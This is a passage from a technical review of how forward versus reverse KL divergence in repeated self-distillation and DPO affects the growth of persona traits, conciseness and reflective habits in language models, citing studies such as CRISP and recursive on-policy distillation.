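No published experiment appears to have varied the direction of the KL over several rounds while measuring persona traits. Shen and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL for persona styles at a single checkpoint, so their results don't show whether a small difference would compound.

The direction of the KL can't by itself explain the trait growth that Roe and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to its data, and DPO comes from an objective with a reverse-KL penalty, but DPO also added a preference for the latest model. The same DPO loss mostly failed to amplify traits when each round restarted.

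Two studies of reasoning come closest to the missing experiment. *CRISP* (2026) teaches a model to reason more briefly by distilling it towards a copy instructed to be concise. The method periodically copies the student's weights into the teacher, so each new teacher is more concise than the last. With reverse KL, Qwen3-14B's solutions to a set of maths problems became up to 56% shorter, and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.3%. With forward KL, training on Qwen3-8B collapsed within about 100 steps. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, and replies grew until they reached the length limit. A persona could include conciseness, but this experiment measured length and accuracy, not how consistently a trait appeared.

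Forward KL can work with a changing teacher. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it with a teacher that had access to the correct solution and copied the student's weights after every update. On a fixed set of wrong solutions, the average probability that the teacher gave to reflective words such as "Wait" rose from 32.8% to 77.4%. Accuracy on competition maths also rose far above that of OPSD, which keeps its teacher frozen. Replies became so long and self-critical that the researchers added training on shorter rewrites. A habit can therefore grow from round to round under a mass-covering loss. The researchers also tried reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but compared them by accuracy and length, so we don't know whether the habit would have grown more or less with a different divergence.
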